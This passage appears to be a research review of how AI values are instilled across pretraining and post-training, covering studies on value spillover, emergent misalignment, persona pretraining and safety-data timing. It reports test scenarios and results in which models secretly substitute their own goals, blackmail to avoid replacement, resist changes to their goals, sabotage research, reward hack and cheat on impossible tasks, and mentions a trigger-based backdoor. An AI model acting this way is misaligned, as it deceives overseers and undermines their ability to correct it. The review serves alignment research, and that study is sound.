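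Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before training. The similarity between written descriptions of two values barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.05. The best methods, which compared the model's internal activity when it applied each value, reached a correlation of 0.45. So values with similar descriptions do not necessarily move together, which fits the odd effects of cooperation training.

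The effects were also fairly symmetrical. Liu and colleagues averaged the effects in the two directions for each pair of values and correlated the resulting matrix with the original, which gave 0.86 to 0.92. A matrix with no symmetry would score about 0.71, so these figures imply a correlation between the two directions of roughly 0.5 for SFT and 0.6 to 0.7 for DPO. The 0.18 in Hunter and colleagues' study is therefore not typical of SFT. Because they used 50 examples per trait, the quirks of individual answers may have affected their result more.

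However, the scenarios are badly suited to finding a general trait, because each time a model acts on one value, it acts against another. Training that made a model better in every way would barely show up in the results, since most gains for one value would be losses for the competing value. The study can show which values move together relative to the others, but not whether Petrova and Burden's general factor exists.

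Liu and colleagues also trained a Qwen model on 64 random sets of six values. They then inserted text that violated those values into the models' responses and tested whether the models still kept to them. Models did so more reliably when the values in their set had more similar persona vectors, with a correlation of 0.43. This suggests that values with similar representations support each other, but every model learned its six values together, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning one first would help a model learn the next.

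### Emergent misalignment

The most striking case of dispositions moving together is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in many unrelated ways. The insecure-code experiments described earlier are the best-known example. Liu and colleagues cite similar results from training models to be sycophantic and to cheat on tasks for reward.

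A shared trait would explain this well, and the GPT-4o feature associated with morally questionable characters is a candidate. But a feature that spreads bad behaviour after bad training may not explain why one well-behaved model is more honest than another.

The trait can also depend on the context. Hunter and colleagues cite an experiment in which models learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The wider misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger. A single number per model, like T in the equations for children, could not represent this dependence.

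Good behaviour does not spread as consistently. Liu and colleagues cite one study in which training on specific positive traits improved behaviour across many tests. In another study they cite, training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic and much more prone to errors. In a third, training on various beneficial values also increased sycophancy. If a single trait ranging from bad to good controlled all these behaviours, training on a good value should have reduced sycophancy.

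The way developers teach a value may affect how broadly it generalises. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that training on demonstrations of good behaviour was often not enough. Teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others was more effective, as was training it on fuller descriptions of its character. Training on fictional stories about admirable AIs improved its behaviour in tests that looked nothing like the stories.

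Such successes seem to be the exception. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Hunter and colleagues' results, because they trained and tested their models on the same sort of short questions. Training could shift many dispositions at once in such conversations but have little effect on how the model acts when it writes code or uses tools.

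## Experiments on when values enter pretraining

Two teams pretrained language models from scratch and added values or safety material at different times to find out whether models should start learning values before post-training. Each team added all its material together, so neither could tell whether learning one value changes how a model learns another. But one team found that values learned early changed the effect of later training, which is close to gating.

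### Writing a character into the training text

Minder and colleagues call their method Synthetic Persona Pretraining. If post-training selects the assistant from characters the model already knows, as Marks and colleagues propose, developers can write the character they want into the pretraining text.

The text came from Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3. A classifier rated every document for harmfulness from 0 to 5. The researchers took every document rated 3 or higher, then randomly sampled enough of the rest to match their token count. The resulting 51.4 million documents were about 10% of the total.

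A Qwen model read each of these documents up to a random point and wrote a first-person reflection. It followed a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and the use of power, and cited the articles that applied. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text. Each one began with a special marker that later introduced the assistant's answers in chat.

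The team trained five versions of a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and five versions of a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens:

| Version | Reflections |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | None |
| Filtered | None, and no learning from the harmful documents |
| Early | Throughout pretraining |
| Late | Only in midtraining |
| Early and late | Throughout pretraining, then again in midtraining |

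Comparing the early and late versions tests the effect of timing. In midtraining, the late version saw the selected documents again with reflections added, but learned only from the reflections. Both versions therefore learned from the same tokens. All five versions then went through the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, in which the Qwen model had rewritten the assistant's answers to fit the constitution.

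The early and late versions differed in more than timing. The late version's midtraining took 72,895 steps instead of about 25,000, because each reflection and its document filled a whole sequence. The learning rate was also falling to zero during those steps, whereas the early version trained on most of its reflections at the full rate.

The late version also learned each document and its reflection at different times, which could matter more. In a side experiment with the smaller model, the researchers kept the reflections throughout pretraining but stopped the model from learning the harmful documents. It then scored close to the ordinary version on following the constitution. Part of the early version's advantage may therefore come from learning a text together with the criticism of it.

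### What the early start changed

Minder and colleagues used three kinds of test. The first has 678 questions about the constitution, each with one action that complies with it and three that don't. In one question, a town wants more households to sign up for composting. Publishing data on the waste that composting keeps out of landfill complies with the article against manipulation, while using a door tag to shame the only household on the block that doesn't compost would break it.

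The second test uses moral dilemmas that the researchers had not targeted in training. For example, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can still get the drug. The score is how often the model chooses a risky action, such as deceiving people. The third test measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, some plain and others disguised or refined to get past its safeguards.

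When asked to pick an answer by letter, the small models chose whichever option came first about 95% of the time. The researchers therefore changed the order of the options and compared the probabilities the models gave them. This removes the bias, but it means the first two tests measure which action a model leans towards when forced to choose, not what it would do in a conversation.

In the 3-billion-parameter model, the early version chose the action that fits the constitution 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary version. On the hardest third of the questions, it beat the late version by about 14 percentage points. On the dilemmas, it chose a risky action about 19 points less often than the late version, which did no better than the ordinary one. The early version also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the ordinary, filtered and late versions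 favoured learning and creativity.

An early start gave no such advantage in resisting harmful requests. The late version did at least as well as the early one, possibly because of a recency effect, and all three versions with reflections did better than the two without.

The researchers varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60%, and the early version kept its lead on values, on both the constitution and the dilemmas. The extra examples mainly helped models resist harmful requests, and most of that benefit came from the first 5%.

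An exception was the group of dilemmas that tests whether a model resists people's attempts to change its behaviour or goals, where the ordinary version made the fewest risky choices. A model with firmer values may be less willing to let people change them, which would be a harmful kind of spillover. But this result comes from one category of dilemmas, and it doesn't show which article was responsible, because the early version learned all 35 together.

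### How far to trust the lead

The early version's lead over the late one grew with scale. On the dilemmas it rose from about 4 points in the smaller model to 19 in the larger, and on the hardest constitution questions from about 7 to 14. Minder and colleagues conclude that small experiments may underestimate the benefit of starting early. That is plausible, but they compared only two sizes, and the larger model was also trained on five times as much text. The growth could come from the extra parameters, the extra text or both.

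In the smaller model, all five versions chose a risky action in 62.7% to 67.0% of the dilemmas. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The confidence intervals account for the choice of questions but not for the randomness of training, and the researchers appear to have pretrained each version with only one seed.

The five versions are also not independent runs. The early-and-late version continues from a checkpoint of the early one, and the late version from a checkpoint of the ordinary one. Both versions with early reflections did well on the dilemmas, and the ordinary and late versions did badly, but this contrast is effectively between just two pretraining runs. A gap of 19 points would be surprisingly large for a difference between seeds, but only new runs could show how large such differences usually are.

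The team's earlier results are a reason for caution. In a preliminary report on the smaller model, Minder and colleagues concluded that early reflections worked better than late ones against harmful requests. A commenter pointed out that the difference was not statistically significant and came mainly from one of the five tests. The researchers agreed that the tests were too easy to separate the models well. On the eight tests in the full paper, the late version is at least as good.

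### Persona binding

Persona binding here means that post-training links the assistant to the character in the reflections. To test whether this link matters, Minder and colleagues trained models on one of two post-training datasets. Both contained the same user prompts, but one had the original answers and the other had answers that the Qwen model had rewritten in the style of the reflections.

On the dilemmas, the early values appeared only after training on the rewritten answers. This training also helped other versions, but much less than it helped the early version. On the constitution and harmful requests, the benefit of matching depended less on what the model had read in pretraining.

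It is less clear what has to match. In the full paper, using the same marker for reflections and assistant answers made little difference. But in the preliminary report on the smaller model, Minder and colleagues had found that using the same marker was crucial. When post-training used a different one, the early version resisted harmful requests no better than the ordinary version.

The checkpoints also suggest that post-training brings out the early values. At the end of pretraining, the early version scored 52.1% on the constitution and the ordinary version 49.3%, a difference that could be chance. The gap on the dilemmas was also only 2.8 points. After both versions went through the same post-training, the gaps grew to 11.5 points on the constitution and 18.2 on the dilemmas. A researcher who tested only the pretrained models would have concluded that the reflections had little effect.

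The team also tested whether the assistant could have a value that never appeared in post-training. For five articles of the constitution, one at a time, they removed every post-training example that cited the article. They gave the model prompts for which a good answer should cite the missing article. The early version still cited it 21% as often, on average, as it did after the full post-training. It cited four of the five articles at least sometimes but never the fifth, which was very rare in the reflections.

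This is good evidence of carry-over, because the model could only have learned those citations in pretraining. The ordinary version never cited a missing article, but it could hardly have done so without being trained on the article's number. It might still have acted on the value behind the article. The experiment shows that the early version retained the ability to invoke a value as the assistant, but not that it acted on that value.

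### How close persona binding is to gating

Rearranging the earlier formula for gating gives

gating = [b(A, then B) − b(neutral, then B)] − [b(A) − b(neutral)]

which is the lead after B minus the lead before it. Let A be the early reflections and B the post-training, and let the ordinary version stand in for the neutral one. If b is the share of dilemmas in which the model avoids a risky action, the gating effect is 18.2 − 2.8 = 15.4 points. The same calculation for the constitution gives 11.5 − 2.8 = 8.7 points.

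These figures are rough because the test changed between the two measurements. The pretrained models received each question as plain text, while the finished assistants received it in chat format. If the character in the reflections appears mainly in response to the marker that introduces the assistant, the plain-text test could have missed values the models already had. Post-training would then have revealed those values without teaching the models anything new about them.

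The midtraining comparison avoids this problem. The late version and the early-and-late version went through the same midtraining from different checkpoints, and the researchers tested both as plain text. Midtraining cut the rate of risky choices from 67.1% to 56.9% in the model with early reflections but had little effect on the model without them. The same data apparently had more effect on a model whose earlier training had included the character.

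This evidence makes gating a serious possibility, but it doesn't test whether learning value A changes how a model learns value B. The reflections and the post-training answers came from the same Qwen model and expressed the same constitution. An early version may learn more from later lessons in the same values simply because they match the character it has already learned.

The ordinary version is also not an ideal control, because it received no extra text in place of the reflections. In side experiments with the smaller model, the researchers replaced the reflections with plain summaries or wrote them in the third person. Either change brought the constitution score close to the ordinary version's, so extra text alone probably doesn't explain the benefit. But the large effect on the dilemmas appeared only in the larger model, and the researchers did not train these controls at that size.

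### Starting safety data later

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the starting point more finely. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until a model received safety data, it trained only on text that the researchers considered safe, so the model that never received any trained only on such text throughout.

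Most of the safety data was made from harmful web pages. A Llama model rewrote some of them to keep the useful facts and explain the dangers. Others became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. In one set of experiments, the researchers also inserted a tag into harmful text so that the model being trained would learn to predict the tag when text was becoming harmful.

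That tag makes a safer way of generating answers possible. Normally, a model picks each token at random from the likeliest candidates. With the tag-guided method, it develops ten possible answers in parallel and repeatedly drops those most likely to lead to the tag. Sam and colleagues tested both methods at several stages, and the best starting point depended on the method and the test:

| Test | Best start, normal sampling | Best start, tag-guided answers |
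|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, after post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, after further training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Attacks optimised against each model | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The paper is inconsistent about the models with further training on mathematics. According to the abstract, the benefits of starting at 20% to 60% are clearest in these models. The results caption instead favours starting at 0% or 20%, and the main text favours roughly 20%. Only the 20% start fits all three descriptions, so these models offer little support for waiting until 60%.

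The tag-guided method probably works best with an early start because it depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful content, and starting early gives the model more time to learn that link. Sam and colleagues checked this by training simple classifiers to tell safe from harmful text using the models' internal activations. The classifiers did best on the models that had seen tagged text from the beginning. But a model that recognises harmful text may still write it, and starting from the beginning was not the safest option under normal sampling.

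For normal sampling, Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may need to learn language and general knowledge first. Safety training could then build on what the model knows, whereas very early safety training might teach it superficial rules. Starting early did not make the models noticeably less capable, with average benchmark scores of 37.2% for the 0% start and 35.6% to 36.7% for the other three. It also made them slightly more willing to answer harmless requests.

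### Timing and amount change together

A model that starts on safety data later also sees less of it, because the data stays in the training mix until pretraining ends. The four models train with safety data for 100%, 80%, 40% and 0% of pretraining. Any curve relating safety to the starting point can therefore equally be drawn as a curve relating safety to the amount of safety data.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that timing must matter as well, because the models with the most safety data were not consistently the safest. But their results rule out only the idea that more safety data is always better. Perhaps 80% is a better amount than 100%, and a model would do equally well if the researchers spread that smaller amount evenly over all of training.

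To separate the effects of timing and amount, researchers would need to train models on the same amount of safety data at different times. The model that starts at 60% gets its safety data in the last 40% of training. A second model could get the same data in the first 40%, and a third could get it spread thinly across the whole run. If only the amount mattered, the three models would be equally safe.

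A recency effect can't easily explain the differences between the three models that received safety data, because all three were still receiving it when pretraining ended.

### Why the two studies disagree

Minder and colleagues cite this work as evidence that earlier safety interventions make models more robust. That claim fits the tag-guided results but not most of the results with normal sampling. The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether starting earliest is best, though much of this comes from measuring different things.

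Both studies tested whether models comply with harmful requests, and their results largely agree. Under normal sampling, neither found a clear advantage in starting from the first token. The strongest evidence for an early start comes from Minder and colleagues' tests of values, and Sam and colleagues ran no comparable tests. A model may be able to learn late in training which requests to refuse, but it may need more time or more varied examples to learn to prefer truthfulness in unfamiliar dilemmas.

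The training data could also matter. Minder and colleagues added one character's judgements to texts that remained in the corpus, then trained the assistant to sound like that character. Sam and colleagues rewrote harmful texts or turned them into refusals, and used standard post-training data. If persona binding is as important as it appears, what Sam and colleagues' models learned early may have been less likely to carry over to the assistant.

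The late starters had also been trained on different text beforehand. Minder and colleagues' late version was trained on the ordinary corpus, including harmful documents, before any reflections were introduced, whereas Sam and colleagues' late starters had been trained only on safe text. Minder and colleagues also compared only starting at the beginning of pretraining with starting at the end, so their experiment would not have shown it if starting a fifth of the way through were best.

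Minder and colleagues' comparison is the better test of timing because they held the amount of value training constant. The late version did worse on values even though any recency effect should have helped it.

Neither study shows how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the pretraining. Sam and colleagues report error bars from five "seeds", but their methods description suggests that these cover repeated sampling of answers from one model, or repeated fitting of a classifier to its activations. Each pretraining run took six or seven days on 32 GPUs, which would explain training each version only once. A modest difference between the 20% and 60% starts could therefore be chance.

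### Small networks with equal doses and many seeds

Researchers can control both dose and chance in networks small enough to train in minutes. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) taught four-layer networks an artificial language that describes people's names, jobs, homes and pets. Some combinations broke a rule. For example, if the rule was that anyone called Bob is a builder, a sentence about Bob the doctor would break it.

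The share of rule-breaking sentences rose from 5% to 80% during pretraining in one group of networks, fell from 80% to 5% in a second, and stayed at 40% in a third. The total amount of rule-breaking text was the same for all three. The researchers then fine-tuned every network on sentences that broke no rules. They ran each main condition with 20 seeds.

The networks were tested with unfinished sentences such as "This person is named Bob and works as a". Before fine-tuning, networks that had recently seen mostly good sentences broke the rules less often than those that had recently seen mostly bad ones, as a recency effect would predict. After fine-tuning, the order reversed. Networks that had started on mostly good sentences broke the rules least, and did as well as networks that had seen only 5% bad sentences throughout. Networks that had started on mostly bad sentences did as poorly as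 those that had seen 80% bad sentences throughout.

The same fine-tuning therefore worked better in networks with a good start, although the total dose was equal. Gating would produce this pattern, and neither recency nor dose can explain it. The difference did not show up when the networks wrote whole sentences, because almost all of those followed the rules after fine-tuning. The experiment also tested only one disposition, following the rules, which the networks learned from 1,200 sentences repeated many times. Bruijns and colleagues say it isn't clear how far the result applies to larger models.

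Another of their experiments did involve two abilities. A small network had to work out from a few examples whether to copy the first or the last symbol in a string. Some networks practised both tasks equally from the start, while others began with mostly one task and gradually got more of the other. The researchers then trained each network to refuse one of the tasks. Networks that had practised both equally also began refusing the other task, at least for a while, but networks that had learned one task before the other rarely did, whichever task came first.

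This seems to be because the networks that learned the tasks in turn used partly separate circuits for them. Disabling the second attention layer in these networks cut accuracy on copying the first symbol to 2% but left accuracy on copying the last at 99%. In the networks trained on both tasks equally, the same change lowered accuracy on both.

If dispositions worked in the same way, teaching honesty and acceptance of correction at different times could reduce how much later training on one spills over into the other. But the evidence for this is limited. Of the 100 networks that practised both tasks equally, only 22 learned to do them well, and the researchers had to leave the rest out of the comparison. The link between separate circuits and less spillover was also much weaker in four-layer networks (a correlation of −0.21) than in two-layer ones (−0.70).

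## Whether early dispositions survive later training and change its effect

Early value training can affect a finished assistant in two ways. The disposition it instills may survive post-training (carry-over), or that disposition may change what the model learns from post-training (gating). Several teams have followed models much larger than Bruijns and colleagues' networks through later training. Their results are mostly about carry-over, with a few signs of gating.

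### Text about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs

Pretraining text contains a lot about AI, including science fiction in which machines turn on people. Some researchers worry that models learn from this text how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary text. For two others, about 1% of the training text was synthetic articles, stories and lecture transcripts about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The fourth model trained on text filtered to remove most mentions of AI.

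The test has 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly substitute its own. The researchers had written training documents about the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents.

Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action on 45% of the first set. The rate was 9% with good examples, 51% with bad examples and 31% with the filter. On the textbook questions, good examples cut the rate from 40% to 6%, while bad examples made no difference.

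All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action on 9% of the first set of questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The effect of the earlier training clearly persisted, at least on multiple-choice questions.

The carry-over may be partly due to the choice of post-training data. The safety examples were mostly about people misusing a model, whereas the test is about deception and power-seeking by the model itself. Post-training did remove most of the differences between the models on a personality test for traits such as narcissism. The good examples also did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

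### When the documents came in

Tice and colleagues also trained versions that read the documents only in midtraining, or only in a stage of 1 billion tokens after it. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action on the first set of questions when told that it was an AI:

| Documents added | Good examples, before post-training | Good examples, after | Bad examples, before post-training | Bad examples, after |
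|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 12% | 51% | 27% |
| Only in midtraining | 6% | 20% | 67% | 47% |
| Only after midtraining | 1% | 14% | 74% | 48% |
| Never | 45% | 41% | 45% | 41% |

Before post-training, documents shown late in training had the largest effect, as recency would predict. Post-training then reversed part of that effect. Even so, showing good examples only in the last short stage before post-training worked almost as well as showing them throughout, with less than a tenth of the data. On this test, the examples therefore did not have to appear early for their effect to survive post-training.

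More surprisingly, models given the bad examples late in training ended up worse than the ordinary model, but the model given them throughout ended up better.

The textbook questions allow a rough calculation of gating, because two of the models started level. Before post-training, the ordinary model and the model with bad examples throughout both chose the misaligned action about 40% of the time. After identical post-training, and again when told that they were AIs, the ordinary model was at 39% and the other at 19%. Counting each fall in misaligned choices as a gain, and using the unrounded figures,

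gating = (40.1 − 19.1) − (39.6 − 38.8) = 20.2 points

Without the statement that the model is an AI assistant, the same calculation gives 11 points. Neither model started with a better score or less room to improve, so their starting scores can't explain the difference. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on text about bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as an earlier study of toxic text had found.

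This figure is unreliable for several reasons. Each version was trained only once, and the ordinary model came from an earlier project and received no neutral documents in place of the bad ones. After post-training, it was also the model most likely to choose an answer by its position. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. This habit may have kept the ordinary model's score high.

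The model with bad examples throughout was also trained on about 11 times as many of them as the late versions were, so the benefit could come from the amount of text rather than its timing.

### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) tested the documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. After pretraining, one copy was trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) with good examples, and a second on the same number with bad examples. A third skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training so that it would not obscure the documents' effect.

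On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copy with good examples did best and the copy with bad examples did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, though, and all three copies chose the aligned action much more often. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions.

The differences between the copies with good and bad examples largely disappeared in conversation. The two scored similarly on five of seven chat tests, including one for deception based on real ChatGPT conversations. On another test, the copy with good examples was less inclined to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The copy with bad examples did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs in fields such as health and law, which measures concern for people's long-term well-being and freedom to choose. Both did at least as well as the third copy on all seven tests.

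The team also tested the models as agents, for example by giving them impossible coding tasks to see whether they would cheat. The average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

So this carry-over was mostly confined to questions that resembled the documents. Tice and colleagues measured alignment only with multiple-choice questions, so their large effects might also have faded in conversation. However, OpenAI added the documents only in midtraining, and its researchers acknowledge that 340 million tokens may be too few, or that starting earlier might work better.

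### Does reading about failures speed up later learning?

The OpenAI researchers tentatively suggest that bad examples sometimes helped because documents about alignment, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly, may make alignment failures more salient to the model. The model might then need fewer examples to learn good behaviour in reinforcement learning. This is a gating hypothesis because it concerns how fast the model learns.

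Final scores can't show whether early dispositions change the effect of later training, because they include any head start from the earlier training. The researchers also recorded scores during reinforcement learning, and nearly all the chat scores rose. But that training rewarded correct answers to technical problems, so any improvement in alignment was a by-product. The documents may also have made the models better at recognising when they were being tested, which the researchers list as something to check.

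A direct test would measure learning speed while the model trains on examples of good behaviour. If p is the share of aligned answers, a suitable measure is

learning speed = change in log(p/(1 − p)) per training step

The logarithm is used because a model's score affects how easily it moves. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive an approximate rule for SFT in which each step changes p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.09 when p is 90%, so the same training signal moves a model at 90% about a third as far as a model at 50%. Measuring the change in log-odds approximately cancels this factor.

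Researchers could then compare copies over a range of scores that all of them pass through. Suppose a copy trained on unrelated documents took 1,000 steps to go from 60% to 80%, and a copy trained on documents about failures took 600. The second copy would be learning roughly 1.7 times as fast, wherever each had started. If the documents about failures gave it only a head start, it would reach 60% sooner but still take 1,000 steps to get from there to 80%.

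The salience hypothesis predicts that good and bad examples will both speed up learning. The later training should use fixed example answers at first, because in reinforcement learning a copy of the model that misbehaves more often is penalised more often, and could learn faster for that reason alone.

Huang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on three base models, although they taught the same disposition twice. They first trained a model to give safe answers, then trained it on unsafe ones until its safety score returned to within half a percentage point of its starting value, and then trained it on safe answers again. The longer the first round of safety training, the faster the model relearned. The same happened when they taught models to write positive or negative film reviews, and when they taught them to misbehave.

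The safety score returned to its starting point, but a trace of the first round remained. In one run with a small Gemma model, the original model gave each token of the safe answers an average probability of about 0.25 (a geometric mean). After a long first round and its reversal, the average was 0.35. So an early disposition can disappear from a behavioural test and still speed up later training. In this case the model may only have retained the wording of the answers, which would not help it learn a different disposition.

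### Alignment elasticity

A model that has learned a new disposition may also drift back towards its earlier behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. It consists of resistance, which is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, which is its tendency to return to that behaviour faster the further alignment training has moved it away.

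Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. A model of limited size has to compress its pretraining data and its alignment data together. If a small third dataset is added, compression of the first two gets worse, in inverse proportion to their size:

(loss of fit to alignment data) / (loss of fit to pretraining data) ≈ (size of pretraining data) / (size of alignment data)

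If a model had 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, its fit to the alignment data would worsen about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The proof treats all three datasets as a single pool, so its result depends on their sizes, not on the order in which the model saw them. By the same reasoning, the larger dataset would dominate even if it came last. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, and Ji and colleagues consider this assumption its main weakness.

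The researchers tested rebound by training models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the largest number of safe answers started out safest but deteriorated fastest, and ended up less safe than the others. The initial drop in safety was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Researchers tested resistance by saving checkpoints during fine-tuning, then training earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in every comparison, though sometimes by as little as 0.0002. The lower loss could reflect resistance, but it could also mean that the earlier checkpoints' answers were easier to predict.

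Later work supports a more limited version of elasticity. Huang and colleagues found the same quick return in the other direction when they trained models to misbehave and then trained them on harmless data. Models that learned only one stock refusal lost their safety faster than models that learned varied ones, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety. But a model whose behaviour has reverted is not back in its original state, because the first round of training leaves a trace. A pull towards pretraining does not explain this by itself.

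Tice and colleagues saw no reversion when they trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. The models' misalignment stayed near its level at the end of post-training. Elasticity may therefore depend on what the later data contain and how thorough the alignment training was.

Elasticity is mainly a claim that what a model learns in pretraining carries over into later training. If it is right, the values in pretraining text matter because a model tends to return to them. It doesn't follow that those values help the model learn other values.

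### Reading the fine-tuning data early

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) studied the timing of training on specialist knowledge rather than values. They used 300 million tokens each of music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs. Developers normally save such data for fine-tuning, but the researchers also mixed it into the pretraining data of models with 1 billion parameters, at up to 5% of the text. They then fine-tuned the models on the same data as usual.

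After fine-tuning, the models that had been trained on the data early had 0.8% to 2.0% lower loss on unseen specialist text than the others. They also forgot less general knowledge. Mixing general text into fine-tuning, a common remedy for forgetting, did not close the gap.

Part of this is carry-over, because these models began fine-tuning with a lower loss and had less left to learn. But fine-tuning also affected them differently, since they did better on unseen text at the same training loss. One had already been trained on the music data about 33 times during pretraining and still overfitted less than a model trained on it for the first time.

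Adding the data early did not always help. With only 30 million tokens of music and a long pretraining run, training repeated the data so often that the model overfitted. Adding the music in the last tenth of pretraining worked better. A company with a short document about its model's values might face the same problem, unless it used the document to generate many varied texts. Baek and colleagues taught the same material in both stages, so their results don't show whether one kind of knowledge helps a model learn another.

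### Following Claude's values through reinforcement learning

Anthropic has tracked the effects of early value training through reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that live up to it. Training on a large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%.

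To see whether such gains last, the team prepared four versions of a small Claude model. The first had only general SFT. The second trained on the constitutional documents before the same SFT. The other two also trained on the documents, but their SFT concentrated on harmlessness or on questions about Claude's values. All four then had reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

The improvements lasted on every group of tests, including scenarios in which the model acts as an agent, which are stronger evidence of carry-over than multiple-choice questions. Kutasov and colleagues go further and conclude that the early training "interacts positively with RL". If they mean that the same reinforcement learning produced a larger gain than it would have without the early training, that would be gating, but a better final model isn't enough to show it.

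Only a comparison of the first two versions isolates the effect of the documents, and the first version was not trained on neutral text in their place. As in Synthetic Persona Pretraining, both stages also aimed to make the same character behave well, so any gating here does not necessarily mean that one value helps with another.

It is unclear why Anthropic's documents affected agents when those in OpenAI's experiment did not. Anthropic's explained the reasons for good behaviour and described the character that the assistant would later play, whereas OpenAI's showed various fictional AIs making choices. Anthropic's later training also rewarded harmlessness. Stories alone probably don't explain the difference, because two sets of stories about admirable AIs worked much worse than scenario-based documents in Tice and colleagues' models.

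Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training has not covered a situation. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research if the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The effect of the safety training seems to have depended partly on the name.

### The case that post-training matters more

The AI Futures Project's 2025 post *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that stories about bad AIs will have little effect on finished models. The group calls pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment and expects both phases of post-training to matter much more. It has an interest in the answer because it writes stories about bad AIs itself, including the scenario *AI 2027*.

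The AI Futures Project concludes that self-fulfilling misalignment usually requires very prominent documents and little subsequent training against it. Its evidence includes an experiment on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. Some of the model's tendency to reward hack survived reinforcement learning that taught it only how to format its answers, but the tendency fell sharply after every kind of post-training that dealt with behaviour. The AI Futures Project also says that a new scenario adds very little to the thousands of existing stories about AI.

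*Value Drifts*, which found that fine-tuning quickly set a model's stances, fits this view, as do OpenAI's results with agents. Tice and colleagues' own comparisons also support it. The released 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, trained without any of the special documents, chose the misaligned action on 13% and 14% of the first set of questions, close to the 12% for the model with good examples throughout. The comparison is loose because the released models had much longer pretraining and fuller post-training, but it suggests that there are other ways to get similar scores.

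The critics' case is weaker where post-training does not address the behaviour. Tice and colleagues' post-training left a 29-point gap between the ordinary model and the one with good examples. In Synthetic Persona Pretraining, early values became more visible after post-training in the same style. Developers can't write safety examples for every situation, so some early dispositions are likely to persist in situations the examples don't cover.

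The critics' argument is also about whether early dispositions survive later training (carry-over), and it leaves open whether they change that training's effect (gating). Tice and colleagues' model with bad examples throughout pretraining lost its bad disposition in post-training, as the critics would expect. But after post-training it did 14 points better on the first set of questions than the model that had never read those examples.

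## Experiments on the order of post-training stages

Post-training is short enough that researchers can run the same stages in several orders and compare the finished models. Some experiments reorder the training methods, such as DPO and GRPO, but keep the content the same. Others use one method throughout and reorder the content, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. Only reordering the content can show directly whether learning one value changes how a model learns another, but reordering the methods can show how an earlier stage affects a later one.

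### DPO and GRPO in both orders

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, reordered only the training methods. (They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who trained models on single values from Claude's constitution.) They built eleven training sets from American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. One group's share of the examples ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and the other group's answers made up the rest. They then trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in five ways: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order.

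A model's agreement with a group is the share of its answers that match that group's majority, leaving out answers that match neither group. On average, all five paths exaggerated the slant in the data. For example, a model trained on data with 70% Democratic answers might agree with Democrats on 85% of the questions, an exaggeration of 15 points.

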